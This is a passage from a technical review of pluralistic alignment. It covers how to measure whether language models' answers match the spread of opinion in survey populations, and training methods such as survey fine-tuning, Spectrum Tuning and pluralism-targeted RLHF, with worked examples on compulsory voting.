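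People tend to prefer responses that match their own views, so some may resist a response that gives their view only one sentence in five. Fu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with OvertonBench. They argue that its automated judge often favours responses with a single stance, so they changed the judge's instructions to ask whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion. This suits their purpose, but the instructions are now different, so their scores cannot be compared with the human ratings reported by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. It also remains unclear whether people would feel represented by the trained model's answers.

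However, chat models present both sides more often after post-training, so at least some developers or raters must have favoured balance. Preferences probably depend on the question. Someone deciding whether to care for a parent at home may welcome several options, but a reader who wanted a quick opinion may stop after the first sentence.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest studying users as they interact with a model, because comparing fixed responses cannot show whether people discover other views. A developer could give some users a one-sided answer about compulsory voting and others an answer that covers several views, then ask each user for the best argument against their own position. The developer could also record how many users read to the end and how many asked the model to pick a side.

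### A weak and a good response

Both of these made-up responses answer the question "Should voting be compulsory?" The first is weak.

> Compulsory voting is a complex issue with many perspectives. On one hand, supporters believe that it promotes civic participation, democratic engagement and active citizenship. On the other hand, critics raise concerns about individual freedom. There are also important social, economic and ethical considerations. Ultimately, the answer depends on your values.

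The second is better, though about twice as long.

> Compulsory voting tends to raise turnout, so the main dispute is whether the state should make people vote. Supporters see voting as a small duty, like jury service, and say a government chosen by nearly everyone has a stronger mandate. Opponents say the right to vote includes the right not to, and that a vote cast to avoid a fine is weak evidence of what the voter wants. For people who refuse to vote on religious grounds, an exemption matters most. A middle course is to require registration but leave voting voluntary. In one Pew survey, 20% of Americans wanted to require everyone to vote and 78% wanted to leave the choice to each citizen.

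| What the good response does | What the weak one does instead |
|---|---|
| States the evidence on turnout, then says what the dispute is about | Calls the issue complex |
| Gives two separate reasons in favour | Gives one reason under three names |
| Explains why opponents object | Names freedom and stops |
| Includes a small minority's objection and a compromise | Mentions unspecified "considerations" |
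| Says how common each side is, and in which population | Gives no idea of support |

An automatic coverage test might not distinguish the two responses well, because the weak one mentions both participation and freedom and could get credit for each. People who hold each view would be better judges, particularly if the developer asks them whether the response gives their actual reason for holding it.

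The good response is still too long for someone who wants a quick answer. Its first sentence and the survey figures would make a reasonable short version, and the model could offer to give the arguments. The short version leaves out the religious objection and the compromise, so a developer who makes it the default should check how many users ask for the rest.

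## Measuring calibration to a population

A model that stands in for survey respondents needs distributional pluralism. A tester can measure how close a model comes to it in five steps:

1. Name the population that the model should match, and say why.
2. Find a survey that put the question to a sample of that population.
3. Choose a distance between distributions before seeing any results.
4. Ask the model the same question and estimate how often it gives each answer.
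5. Work out how much of the measured distance could be due to chance.

Two testers can reach different conclusions about how well the same model matches the same survey, because the result depends heavily on which distance measure they choose and how they obtain the model's distribution of answers.

### The population and its answers

For a pilot of an American election survey, the reference population should be American voters. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a whole population, a country and a demographic subgroup are different targets even when the figures come from the same survey. A narrower group allows a more specific claim, but the survey will include fewer people from that group.

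*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which many researchers use for the United States. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with answers from the public as a whole and from 60 demographic groups. The share of people who gave an answer is the sum of the survey weights of everyone who chose it, where all the weights add up to one. Pew gives more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in its sample, so a tester who ignores the weights compares the model with the sample instead of the public.

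*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) provides GlobalOpinionQA for other countries. It combines 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. According to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), the latest wave of the World Values Survey questioned random samples of adults in 66 countries between 2018 and 2023. Some of those answers are now eight years old, and a model's answers may differ from them because opinion has changed.

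### Choosing a distance

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses as an example an OpinionQA question about what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. The table compares the public's answers with those of an invented model.

| Answer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% | 95% |
| Important, but not a top priority | 34.0% | 5% |
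| A lower priority | 8.2% | 0% |
| Should not be done | 3.9% | 0% |

The model picks the majority answer, so it would pass a test that checked only the most common answer. But it never gives either of the answers that 12% of people chose.

Total variation is half the sum of the gaps between the two columns:

½ (0.412 + 0.290 + 0.082 + 0.039) ≈ 0.41

About 41% of the model's answers would have to change for the two distributions to match. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.19 with logarithms to base 2, and its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is about 0.44. With natural logarithms, they are about 0.13 and 0.36. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the public is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to answers that some people chose.

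None of these measures takes the order of the answers into account. If everyone had answered "a top priority", a model that always said "important, but not a top priority" would get the same score as one that always said "should not be done". Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, with each step along the scale costing the same. For ordered answers, it equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The public's running totals are 53.8%, 87.8% and 96.0%, and the model's are 95%, 100% and 100%, which gives

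0.412 + 0.122 + 0.040 ≈ 0.57 scale steps

They divide this by the longest possible move, here three steps, and subtract the result from one to get an alignment score. The invented model scores 0.81, which seems fairly good. Every answer needs a position on the scale, so they leave out refusals and put final options such as "neither" at the average of the other positions.

The choice of distance measure can reverse the ranking of two models. The next table compares the invented model with one that gives each of the four answers 25% of the time, regardless of public opinion.

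| Distance from the public | Invented model | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (base 2) | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Wasserstein distance, in scale steps | 0.57 | 0.88 |

The even split is closer by every measure except Wasserstein distance, which is much larger for the even split because it puts many answers at the wrong end of the scale. Wasserstein distance is usually the better choice for ordered answers, but it can be small even when a model never gives a minority's answer. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting both the overall distance and which answers the model leaves out.

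Expected calibration error is a different kind of measure, which researchers mostly use for questions with correct answers. A tester sorts a model's predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its top answer, and calculates

Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |share that were right − average confidence|

over all the bins. For an opinion question, "right" can mean that the top answer matches that of a randomly chosen respondent. On education spending, the invented model is 95% confident but right for only 53.8% of respondents, a gap of 0.41. Over many questions, such gaps can cancel. If a model gives its top answer 60% on two questions, and 80% of people choose that answer on one and 40% on the other, the error is zero even though both predictions are wrong by 20 points. It also ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the other answers,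 so it can supplement a distance but not replace one.

### Three ways to obtain the model's distribution

Testers usually estimate a model's distribution in one of these ways.

- Token probabilities: list the options with letters, record the probability the model gives each letter as the next token, and rescale these to add up to one.
- Repeated sampling: ask the question in many fresh conversations and count the answers.
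- Stated percentages: ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option.

Token probabilities and repeated sampling should agree if the model replies with a single letter and the temperature is 1. Temperature is a setting that sharpens the model's probabilities below 1 and flattens them above 1. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that the two methods gave very similar results on World Values Survey questions. The results are more likely to differ when a model reasons before answering, because the answer then depends on reasoning the model hasn't yet written when the tester reads the probabilities.

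The percentages a model states can be very different from its token probabilities. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models how often a biased coin lands on heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities were far from the probability given in the prompt. The models did much better when they stated the probability or wrote out 30 flips in one reply.

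They then asked models to simulate groups of people on OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about which books people would read. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers.

| Model | Stated percentages | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
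| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

Guessing that people divide equally among the options would score 0.363, and all three models did worse than that when judged by their unadjusted token probabilities. Adjusting the temperature fixed most of this for the two GPT models but little of it for Llama, so overconfidence explains only some of the poor results.

A model's token probabilities and its stated percentages can put different answers first. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three open models simulate people from 66 countries and regions. On 37% of World Values Survey questions, the answer with the highest token probability was not the one with the highest stated percentage. Neither method was consistently better at finding the most common human answer, but stated percentages had a more realistic spread. The average entropy, which is higher when answers are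 more evenly spread, was 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities.

The right method therefore depends on how people will use the model. If a program simulates respondents by drawing answers at random from the model's stated percentages, the tester should check those percentages. For a chatbot, the tester should repeatedly sample the text it generates, using the product's system prompt and settings, because a chatbot that can describe public opinion accurately may still give nearly every user the same answer.

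Liu, Kaneko and Chu propose a weighted average of token probabilities and stated percentages as a compromise. Across six models and three datasets, the top answer in this mixture matched the model's most likely answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for stated percentages alone. However, total variation distance from the human answers was also higher, at 0.338 compared with 0.288. The mixture describes what users get only if a program draws answers from it. In arguing for it, they also assume that the model always gives its most likely answer, but many products sample, so some users get less likely answers.

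Stated percentages are more accurate than repeated sampling for some models but not others. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two methods on nine tasks and found that stated percentages were closer to human answers for most general-purpose models. Models specialised in predicting human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated percentages.

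### When a closed model hides its probabilities

Most companies that sell access to models reveal only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026). This may be enough for a question with four options, if all four letters are among them. It is much less useful for an open question, such as which of 300 airports someone would fly to, because the names can be several tokens long and the tester would have to work out the probability of each name.

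If a company doesn't reveal a model's probabilities, researchers can still sample its answers repeatedly or ask it to state percentages. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting*, compared these two methods on three surveys, along with a third, sampling one answer to each of several paraphrases of the question. Their main results cover five models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2. Asking for percentages gave an average of 80.1% on the alignment score from OpinionQA, compared with 64.0% for repeated sampling and 64.1% for paraphrasing.

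The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling because it uses only five sampled answers per question. With five draws, every share has to be a multiple of 20%, so an answer that 3.9% of people give will appear either too often or not at all. On the education question, a model that matched the public perfectly would score only 87.5% on average. The models scored far lower, so the small number of draws cannot fully explain their low scores.

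### The order and labels of the options

A model may favour an option because of its position or its letter. Suppose a model has no view on compulsory voting but picks the first option 70% of the time. It will seem to support compulsory voting if "yes" is listed first and to oppose it if "no" is. Averaging the results from both orders removes this bias and gives 50% for each answer, but that could still be mistaken for an evenly divided opinion.

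A tester should therefore ask each question with the options in several orders, match the answers back to their wording, and report the average result and how much the results vary. For an ordered scale, forward and reverse are usually enough, since a shuffled scale would be confusing. Replacing the letters with numbers or with the answers themselves is also worthwhile. If the tester uses token probabilities, "A" with and without a space before it may count as different tokens, and the tester has to add their probabilities.

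Santurkar and colleagues presented options in the survey's order for their main results. They report that their findings held when they repeated the analysis with other orders and prompt templates. Those findings are averages over many questions, so a model's answer to any single question could still depend on the order. Order also affects people, so if a survey showed everyone the options in one fixed order, its percentages may contain some of the same bias.

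### Allowing for sampling error

Even a perfect model will appear to differ from the public, because the model's percentages and the public's are both estimates. If 20% of a random sample of 1,000 people support compulsory voting, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. For a subgroup of 50 people, it is about 11 points. Uneven survey weights make both margins wider.

The error on the model's side depends on the number of draws. The table shows the average total variation that a perfect model would score on a yes-or-no question to which exactly 20% of the population says yes.

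| Answers drawn from the model | Average total variation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.01 |

Questions with more options have higher floors. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 draws from the true human distributions in their datasets would score 0.115 on average. That floor accounts for a large part of GPT-4's score of 0.278 when it listed 30 answers, though one can't simply be subtracted from the other.

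A tester can estimate the uncertainty by randomly resampling the survey's respondents and the model's answers, recalculating the distance each time and reporting the range. The tester can also split the respondents into two random halves and measure the distance between them. If the model's distance from the survey is no larger than the distance between the halves, the data cannot show a closer match.

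*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark that includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a sensible design for limiting these errors. It simulates only about 100 respondents per question but takes the human percentages from the full survey. It also runs each simulated respondent twice to measure how much the model's answers vary by chance.

### How a good score can mislead

A model can score well on a population because that population's answers are evenly spread. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B with opinion in the 66 countries and regions, Mongolia came second, level with several Western countries. The model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers were spread nearly evenly over the options, and the model's stated percentages were also fairly even. Comparing each score with the score of an even split would show where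 this happens.

Errors can also cancel between groups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a certain answer. A model that swaps the two figures matches the combined population exactly, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.6.

A model can match every group's distribution of answers to each question and still misrepresent how the answers are related. Suppose half of a population supports compulsory voting, half supports compulsory identity cards, and they are the same people. A model that supports each half the time, independently, matches the population on each question. But only a quarter of its simulated respondents support both, instead of half. A researcher who used them to study which opinions go together would find no correlation between these two, although they are perfectly correlated in the population.

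In January 2026, Williams, Weeber and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They used Phi-3, a small model, to simulate ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, on 193 World Values Survey questions, drawing 500 answers to each question. They compared describing the group in the prompt with using OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 fine-tuned on each group's Reddit posts. OpinionGPT was closer than prompting to the human answers on individual questions for eight of the ten groups.

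To test the links between questions, they calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlated across the groups, for people and for each model. They then scored how well each model's correlations matched those of people, with 1 being a perfect match.

| | Between questions | Between topics |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt describing the group | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
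| Human answers shuffled at random | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods did poorly. The one that was better on single questions was worse on this test, although its correlations between questions were slightly closer in size to the human ones. The main limitation is that each correlation uses ten group averages, not individual respondents. The test can show that groups with high scores on one question also have high scores on another, but not whether the same people hold both opinions. Testing that would require a model to answer a whole questionnaire as one person, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Anyone simulating an electorate should do this, because single-question scores don't measure combinations of views.

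Two measures can also give opposite impressions of the same answers. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had six models reproduce a survey of 20 practitioners who handle security alarms. By Jensen-Shannon divergence, the models agreed closely with the practitioners. By chi-square divergence, most of them agreed poorly. This second measure is

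Σ (model's share − people's share)² / people's share

so a given error counts for more when few people chose the answer. If a model gives an answer 10 points too often, this adds 0.02 to the sum when half of the people chose it and 0.2 when 5% did. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models got the general shape right but gave rare answers too often.

Part of the contrast comes from the study's formulas for turning the two divergences into scores. For the invented model on education spending, one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.81, whereas the chi-square score, 1/(1 + χ²), is 0.59. Neither number means much without a baseline, such as the score of an even split. The sample was also so small that each practitioner accounts for five percentage points, and if nobody in it chose an answer that the model gives, the chi-square formula divides by zero. The study gives a good reason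 to report more than one measure, but it is weak evidence about how often models exaggerate rare opinions.

### What demographic descriptions do

The usual way to get a model to answer as a subgroup would is to describe the group in the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues tried three versions, which gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, provided a short biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member. Most models moved closer to the group's answers, but only modestly, and groups that a model represented poorly at the start remained so.

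Kambhatla and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding a description. Across their five main models, it raised the average alignment of stated percentages from 80.1% to 81.1% and left the average for sampled answers unchanged at 64.0%. Some individual scores changed greatly, in both directions. On World Values Survey questions, the description raised Claude 3.5's score for sampled answers from 51.0% to 56.8% but lowered OLMo 2's from 74.9% to 60.0%. Correcting the models' percentages with a simple regression on real survey answers helped far more.

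Naming a population in the prompt can make a model overstate how common an answer is in that population. Durmus and colleagues asked a model from Anthropic whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, although about 31% of Russians chose that answer. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9%, while "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians chose, received 0.5%.

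The experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that such prompts generally have this weakness. Describing the group brought the model's answers closer to the human answers for nine of the ten groups, but it also made the model's answers less varied, often reducing them to a single option. OpinionGPT, by contrast, tended to overstate how much members of a group disagree. For both methods, a tester should check whether the model's answers vary as much as the group's, as well as measure the distance between the two.

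The wording of these prompts may contribute to the problem. The most typical answer is a reasonable reply to "How would someone from Russia respond?" because the question is about one typical person.

### Results for recent models

Newer models show little sign of being better calibrated. Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models' stated percentages had an average total variation of 0.288 from the human answers, while the 2024 models scored between 0.226 and 0.291 on the same three collections of surveys. For GPT-4.1's token probabilities, the published scores imply a total variation of 0.55 on OpinionQA, 0.70 on the book survey and 0.48 on GlobalOpinionQA, compared with GPT-4's average of 0.55. The newer figures come from prompts that only described the group, while the older ones also include prompts with real survey results as examples,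 so the comparison slightly favors the older models.

In all these tests, a model may have seen the published survey results in training. To avoid this, *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Koreans chose instant noodles under different conditions. The models reproduced the differences between conditions reasonably well. But for the number of packets people would buy, no model came closer to the human distribution than a baseline that pooled everyone's answers across conditions. Detailed descriptions of the buyers improved this match. Asking the models to reason explicitly made it worse, especially when the prompt asked for more reasoning.

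None of these models is among the strongest available in autumn 2026. A more capable model may well state more accurate percentages, since that depends largely on knowledge. It is less clear that its own answers would vary more, because the narrowing that post-training causes does not come from a lack of knowledge.

### Whether survey answers are a fair stand-in for views

A more basic objection is that a multiple-choice answer is a poor measure of a person's view, and a worse one of a model's. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that these surveys were not designed for language models, so it is uncertain what they measure when a model takes them. Williams and colleagues add that closed questions may miss faults that appear in open-ended text, and that the World Values Survey has Western assumptions built into its questions. Surveys also record which answers people choose but not why, so a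 model could match the percentage of Americans who favour compulsory voting (20%) but argue for it in ways that none of them would.

The objection is weak when the model's job is to fill in questionnaires, since the test and the task are then the same. It is much stronger when a developer uses a survey score to claim that a chatbot represents the public, because chatbots seldom have to answer multiple-choice questions.

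A closer test for a chatbot is to ask the question as a user would, sample a few hundred free-text responses, and have people label each one with the survey answer it supports, or "none" if it takes no side. The tester can then measure the distance between the distribution of labels and the distribution of survey answers. The tester should report the share of "none" separately, because the distance describes only the responses that took a side, which may be a minority.

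Santurkar and colleagues warn against optimising models for their dataset as a benchmark without considering the intended use. Training a model to score well could teach it to answer Pew's questions in the right proportions without changing how it responds to people who ask about the same subjects in their own words. Testing it on questions from a survey not used in training, including some in free text, would help detect this.

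## Training a model to match a population

A developer whose model's answers differ too much from a population's can correct the answers after the model produces them, fine-tune the model on survey data, or change the reward in preference optimisation. Correcting answers takes little compute and is easy to redo when a new survey comes out, but it works only for percentages and multiple-choice answers, so changing what a chatbot writes requires training.

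### Correcting the model's percentages

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which raises each answer's probability *p* to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature τ above 1 flattens the distribution.

In the earlier example, raters split 60–40 against compulsory voting, and training at β = 10 turned the model's even starting split into 98–2. A temperature of 10 restores 60–40 exactly, because training raised the raters' odds to the 10th power and the temperature takes the 10th root. But no temperature can change which answer is more likely. If 60% of the population supported compulsory voting instead, raising the temperature could bring this model close to 50–50 but no further.

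Jo compared temperature scaling with fine-tuning on OpinionQA, using the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers.

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| The best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning, on questions left out of training | 0.13 |

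Finding the best temperature for a question requires knowing how people answered it, so that row shows only the best result the method could achieve. A high temperature is also useless for written answers, because it makes every word less predictable and soon produces gibberish.

Kambhatla and colleagues learn the correction from human answers by fitting a regression that takes the share a model gives to an option and predicts the share of people who chose it. They then rescale the predictions to add up to one. Across three surveys and 15 models, this improved alignment in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model and method of obtaining percentages, and the average improvement was 16.3%. As few as five distributions of human answers were enough to fit the regression. The correction worked less well for some demographic groups than for others.

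The gains were largest where the original percentages were least accurate. When the prompt did not describe the group, average alignment for the five main models rose from 64.0% to 84.6% for sampled answers and from 80.1% to 85.1% for stated percentages. Some of this improvement may not come from the language model. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method scored exactly 80.3% after correction, which could have happened if the regression gave every option the same share regardless of the model's percentages. Anyone using this method should compare it with an even split and with a forecast based only on past surveys.

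### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning can use the cross-entropy loss from pretraining, with the survey's percentages as the target. If *P* is the public's distribution and *Q* is the model's, the loss on a question is

−Σ *P* log *Q* = −Σ *P* log *P* + KL(*P* ‖ *Q*)

The first term on the right depends only on how divided people are, so, as in pretraining, the loss is smallest when the model matches the public. For a population split 60–40, the loss is 0.67 if the model also splits 60–40, 0.69 if it splits 50–50 and 1.58 if it splits 98–2. Training on only the majority's answer to each question would instead push the model towards giving that answer every time.

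Jo trained a model on about 1,050 questions and says it beats temperature scaling, but it beats only the version that uses a single temperature. That version achieved more than half of the improvement without any training, so much of what the model learned may have been to spread its answers more evenly.

In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others. The model improved on all but one of the reported pairings. The largest gains were on trust in institutions, after training on COVID or politics, and on the culture surrounding technology, after training on technology. Some pairs of topics gained more than others, which suggests that the model also learned something about how opinions on related subjects go together. Just becoming less confident can help a model a little on every topic, but it would not explain these differences. A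 developer should still collect survey answers on the topics that matter most for the product.

Jo asked the survey-trained model eight open questions, including its views on the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 responses to each. The responses were not discernibly different from the original model's. The comparison was informal, but it supports the worry that a model can learn to pick answer letters in the right proportions without changing how it answers ordinary questions.

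The trained model did worse on most of the 15 subjects that Jo shows from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Flatter probabilities alone would not cause this, because the score depends only on the model's top answer. Jo suspects that training on answer letters confused the model about letters in other tests.

Jo trained a model on short written answers to questions from *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people to name, for instance, something people read besides books. Total variation distance on unseen questions fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. The model improved on MMLU but got worse at writing. It cut off about a third of its short stories and consistently told jokes without the punchline, probably because the training rewarded it for stopping after a few words. A developer could try to prevent this by mixing longer texts into the training data.

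We cannot tell from one small model how well survey training works in general. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025), which Dierking and colleagues cite, applied the approach to SubPOP, a much larger collection of survey data. SubPOP separates the answers by subpopulation, so a model can learn how groups differ, while Jo's training data contained only the public's overall percentages.

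### Spectrum Tuning

Surveys are only one source of questions with many acceptable answers. Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts from a pretrained model and also trains it on poems, random draws and people's ratings, in the hope that the model will learn to match distributions it has never seen.

1. Pick a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, and take its description and a set of examples. Each example has an output and, if needed, an input such as the survey question.
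2. Put the examples in random order and join them to the description in one long text. Leave out the description in about a fifth of cases.
3. Have the model predict the text, but count the loss only on the outputs. If the description is missing, ignore the first output too, since the model has little to base it on.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, and go through the data only once.

Training on the data only once discourages the model from memorising particular answers. Suppose a text contains ten Americans' answers on compulsory voting. The model has to predict the first answer from the description alone. If 20% of Americans say yes, predicting 20% gives the lowest average loss, 0.50. A model that puts 99.9% on "no" has an average loss of 1.38, because its loss is very high whenever someone says yes. For each later answer, the model can also use the ones before it. If most of the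 first nine people said yes, it should raise its estimate for the tenth, but not to 100%.

Sorensen and colleagues tested Spectrum Tuning on seven datasets kept out of training. After tuning, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target was significantly lower than the pretrained model's in 10 of 21 comparisons, about the same in 10 and higher in 1. The table gives the pretrained model's figures for four of the datasets, followed by the figures after tuning.

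| Dataset | Gemma-3-12b | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094, 0.077 | 0.088, 0.090 | 0.108, 0.091 |
| Which books people would read | 0.063, 0.051 | 0.088, 0.070 | 0.061, 0.046 |
| Personality inventory | 0.126, 0.083 | 0.093, 0.100 | 0.087, 0.063 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.071, 0.021 | 0.059, 0.051 | 0.124, 0.032 |

The gains on opinion surveys are modest, though all three models come much closer to the target than their instruction-tuned versions. The comparison understates the benefit, because Spectrum Tuning also raised the probability of a valid answer from about 50% to over 90%.

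To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers trained versions that each changed one thing. These are the average divergences over all models and datasets.

| Version | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 |
| Loss on the first output only | 0.067 |
| Loss on the last output only | 0.103 |
| A tenth of the data | 0.086 |
| The same small amount of data, from tasks that test knowledge and ability | 0.111 |
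| Starting from the instruction-tuned model | 0.069 |
| Pretrained model, no further training | 0.083 |

When the prompt contains no examples, training on the first output alone brings the model as close to a population as counting the loss on every output, because the first output is where the model has to predict a whole distribution from a description. Training on the later outputs mainly helps the model learn from examples. With three examples and no description, the full method produced 42 distinct valid outputs per 100 attempts, compared with 33 for training on the first output only.

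The method needs a lot of data. With a tenth of the 38,800 training texts, it did no better than the pretrained model. But it can also start from an instruction-tuned model, which helps developers when a company hasn't released the pretrained version.

The main drawback is weaker performance as a chat assistant. Spectrum-Tuned models do about as well as pretrained models on general tests, and usually worse than instruction-tuned ones. They often fail to meet requirements such as "in five words". People judged responses from the Gemma version to two sets of open-ended prompts. The Gemma version gave more distinct usable answers than either the pretrained or the instruction-tuned model on one set, but did no better than the pretrained model on the other, where many prompts had specific requirements.

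Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best chat response and matching a distribution may fundamentally conflict, in which case developers would need separate models. Separate models make sense for now, because a survey tool can use a Spectrum-Tuned model without changing the chat assistant.

### Adding a pluralism target to the reward

A developer who wants to keep the benefits of preference training can instead add a penalty for drifting from a chosen mix of views. Dierking and colleagues call this mix a pluralism target. If *q* is the target and *p* is how often the model expresses each perspective, their objective is

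(average of *r* under π) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/η) KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective. The third penalises the distance from the target, and a smaller η makes it stronger. At the optimum, the share of each perspective is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α, where α = β / (β + η)

This is a geometric mix of the distribution from ordinary RLHF and the developer's target. In the compulsory-voting example, ordinary RLHF at β = 10 gives odds of about 57.7 to 1 that an answer opposes compulsory voting, and a 60–40 target gives odds of 1.5 to 1. With η = 10, α is one half, so the new odds are the square root of 57.7 × 1.5, or about 9.3 to 1. The table shows the resulting split between answers against and in favour.

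| η | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No target | 98–2 | almost 100–0 |
| 10 | 90–10 | 98–2 |
| 1 | 68–32 | 69–31 |
| 0.1 | 61–39 | 61–39 |

Under ordinary RLHF, the minority view vanishes as β grows. Adding a target always preserves some share for it, but that share can be small if the penalty is weak. At η = 10, stronger preference training brings the split back to 98–2. Developers therefore have to check the resulting split rather than assume the model will match the target.

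Only the balance between perspectives changes. Among responses that support compulsory voting, for example, the model still favors those with the highest reward as strongly as it would under ordinary RLHF. It can therefore learn from raters how to write well without also learning which side most of them took.

Dierking and colleagues say that older methods offer less control. Some adjust a model until its outputs match chosen statistics but cannot include a separate reward. Group Distributional Preference Optimization, from Yao and colleagues, has the model choose a belief and then write a response that fits it. This method needs training responses labelled with the beliefs they express, and most preference datasets lack these labels.

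### How stance-distribution matching works in practice

The formula requires knowing which perspective each response expresses. Stance-distribution matching (SDM), the practical version of the method, uses a language model to identify it.

1. One judge decides whether a prompt bears on the value in question, such as individualism versus collectivism.
2. The model being trained writes eight responses to the prompt, and another judge places each on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 and 7 are the two poles.
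3. A running count records how common each position has been in about the last 256 responses.
4. Each response earns its ordinary reward plus a bonus of (1/η) log(target share / recent share) for the position it takes.

With η = 1, if the target is 40% support for compulsory voting and only 10% of recent responses have supported it, another supporting response receives a bonus of log 4, or about 1.39. An opposing response receives a penalty of about 0.41. The bonus shrinks as the share of supporting responses approaches 40%.

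The tests so far are preliminary. Dierking and colleagues report two training runs on a small Llama 3 model. In each, they rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target distribution for another value. By default, the model favored the rewarded side 97% of the time after training in the first run, up from 43%, and 91% in the second, up from 82%. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second, so neither came very close. In the second run, many questions involved both values, and the reward worked against the target.

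Both targets gave the neutral midpoint of the scale a share of zero. In the second run, most of the progress came from reducing neutral answers from 24% to 14%. That suits a model standing in for survey respondents, but an assistant trained this way would give fewer balanced answers. The researchers also leave for future work testing whether models trained with SDM can still take up a requested view.

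Another problem is that the running count pools responses to different prompts. Suppose a developer sets a 60–40 target between opposing and supporting state compulsion, and the training data cover five policies, including compulsory voting. The model could always oppose three of the policies and support the other two. It would match the pooled target exactly, but it would give the same answer every time it was asked a given question, and the average total variation distance from a 60–40 split on each question would be 0.48.

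Dierking and colleagues defend pooling as arguably more natural. They say that in ordinary use, perspectives need to surface in the right proportions across prompts, but the model doesn't need to change its stance when someone repeats a request. That may be reasonable for a broad trait such as risk tolerance. But pooling is a poor way to prevent viewpoint suppression, because people who ask about compulsory voting gain nothing from the model's answers on other policies. For contested questions and survey simulation, the target has to apply to each question separately, and estimating the shares then requires many more responses per prompt.

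### Using several reward models

The majority's preference dominates in ordinary RLHF partly because one reward model has to represent everyone. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the reward models that prefer one response have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer a response against compulsory voting to one in favor, reward models with 60% of the weight should prefer it too.

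The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward model and, for each request, picks one of the language models at random according to the weights. Each language model may collapse onto a single view, but the group still produces both views. The developer can also show users all of the answers or let them choose a model. The method needs no information about who the raters are, so it doesn't have to assume that everyone in a demographic group agrees.

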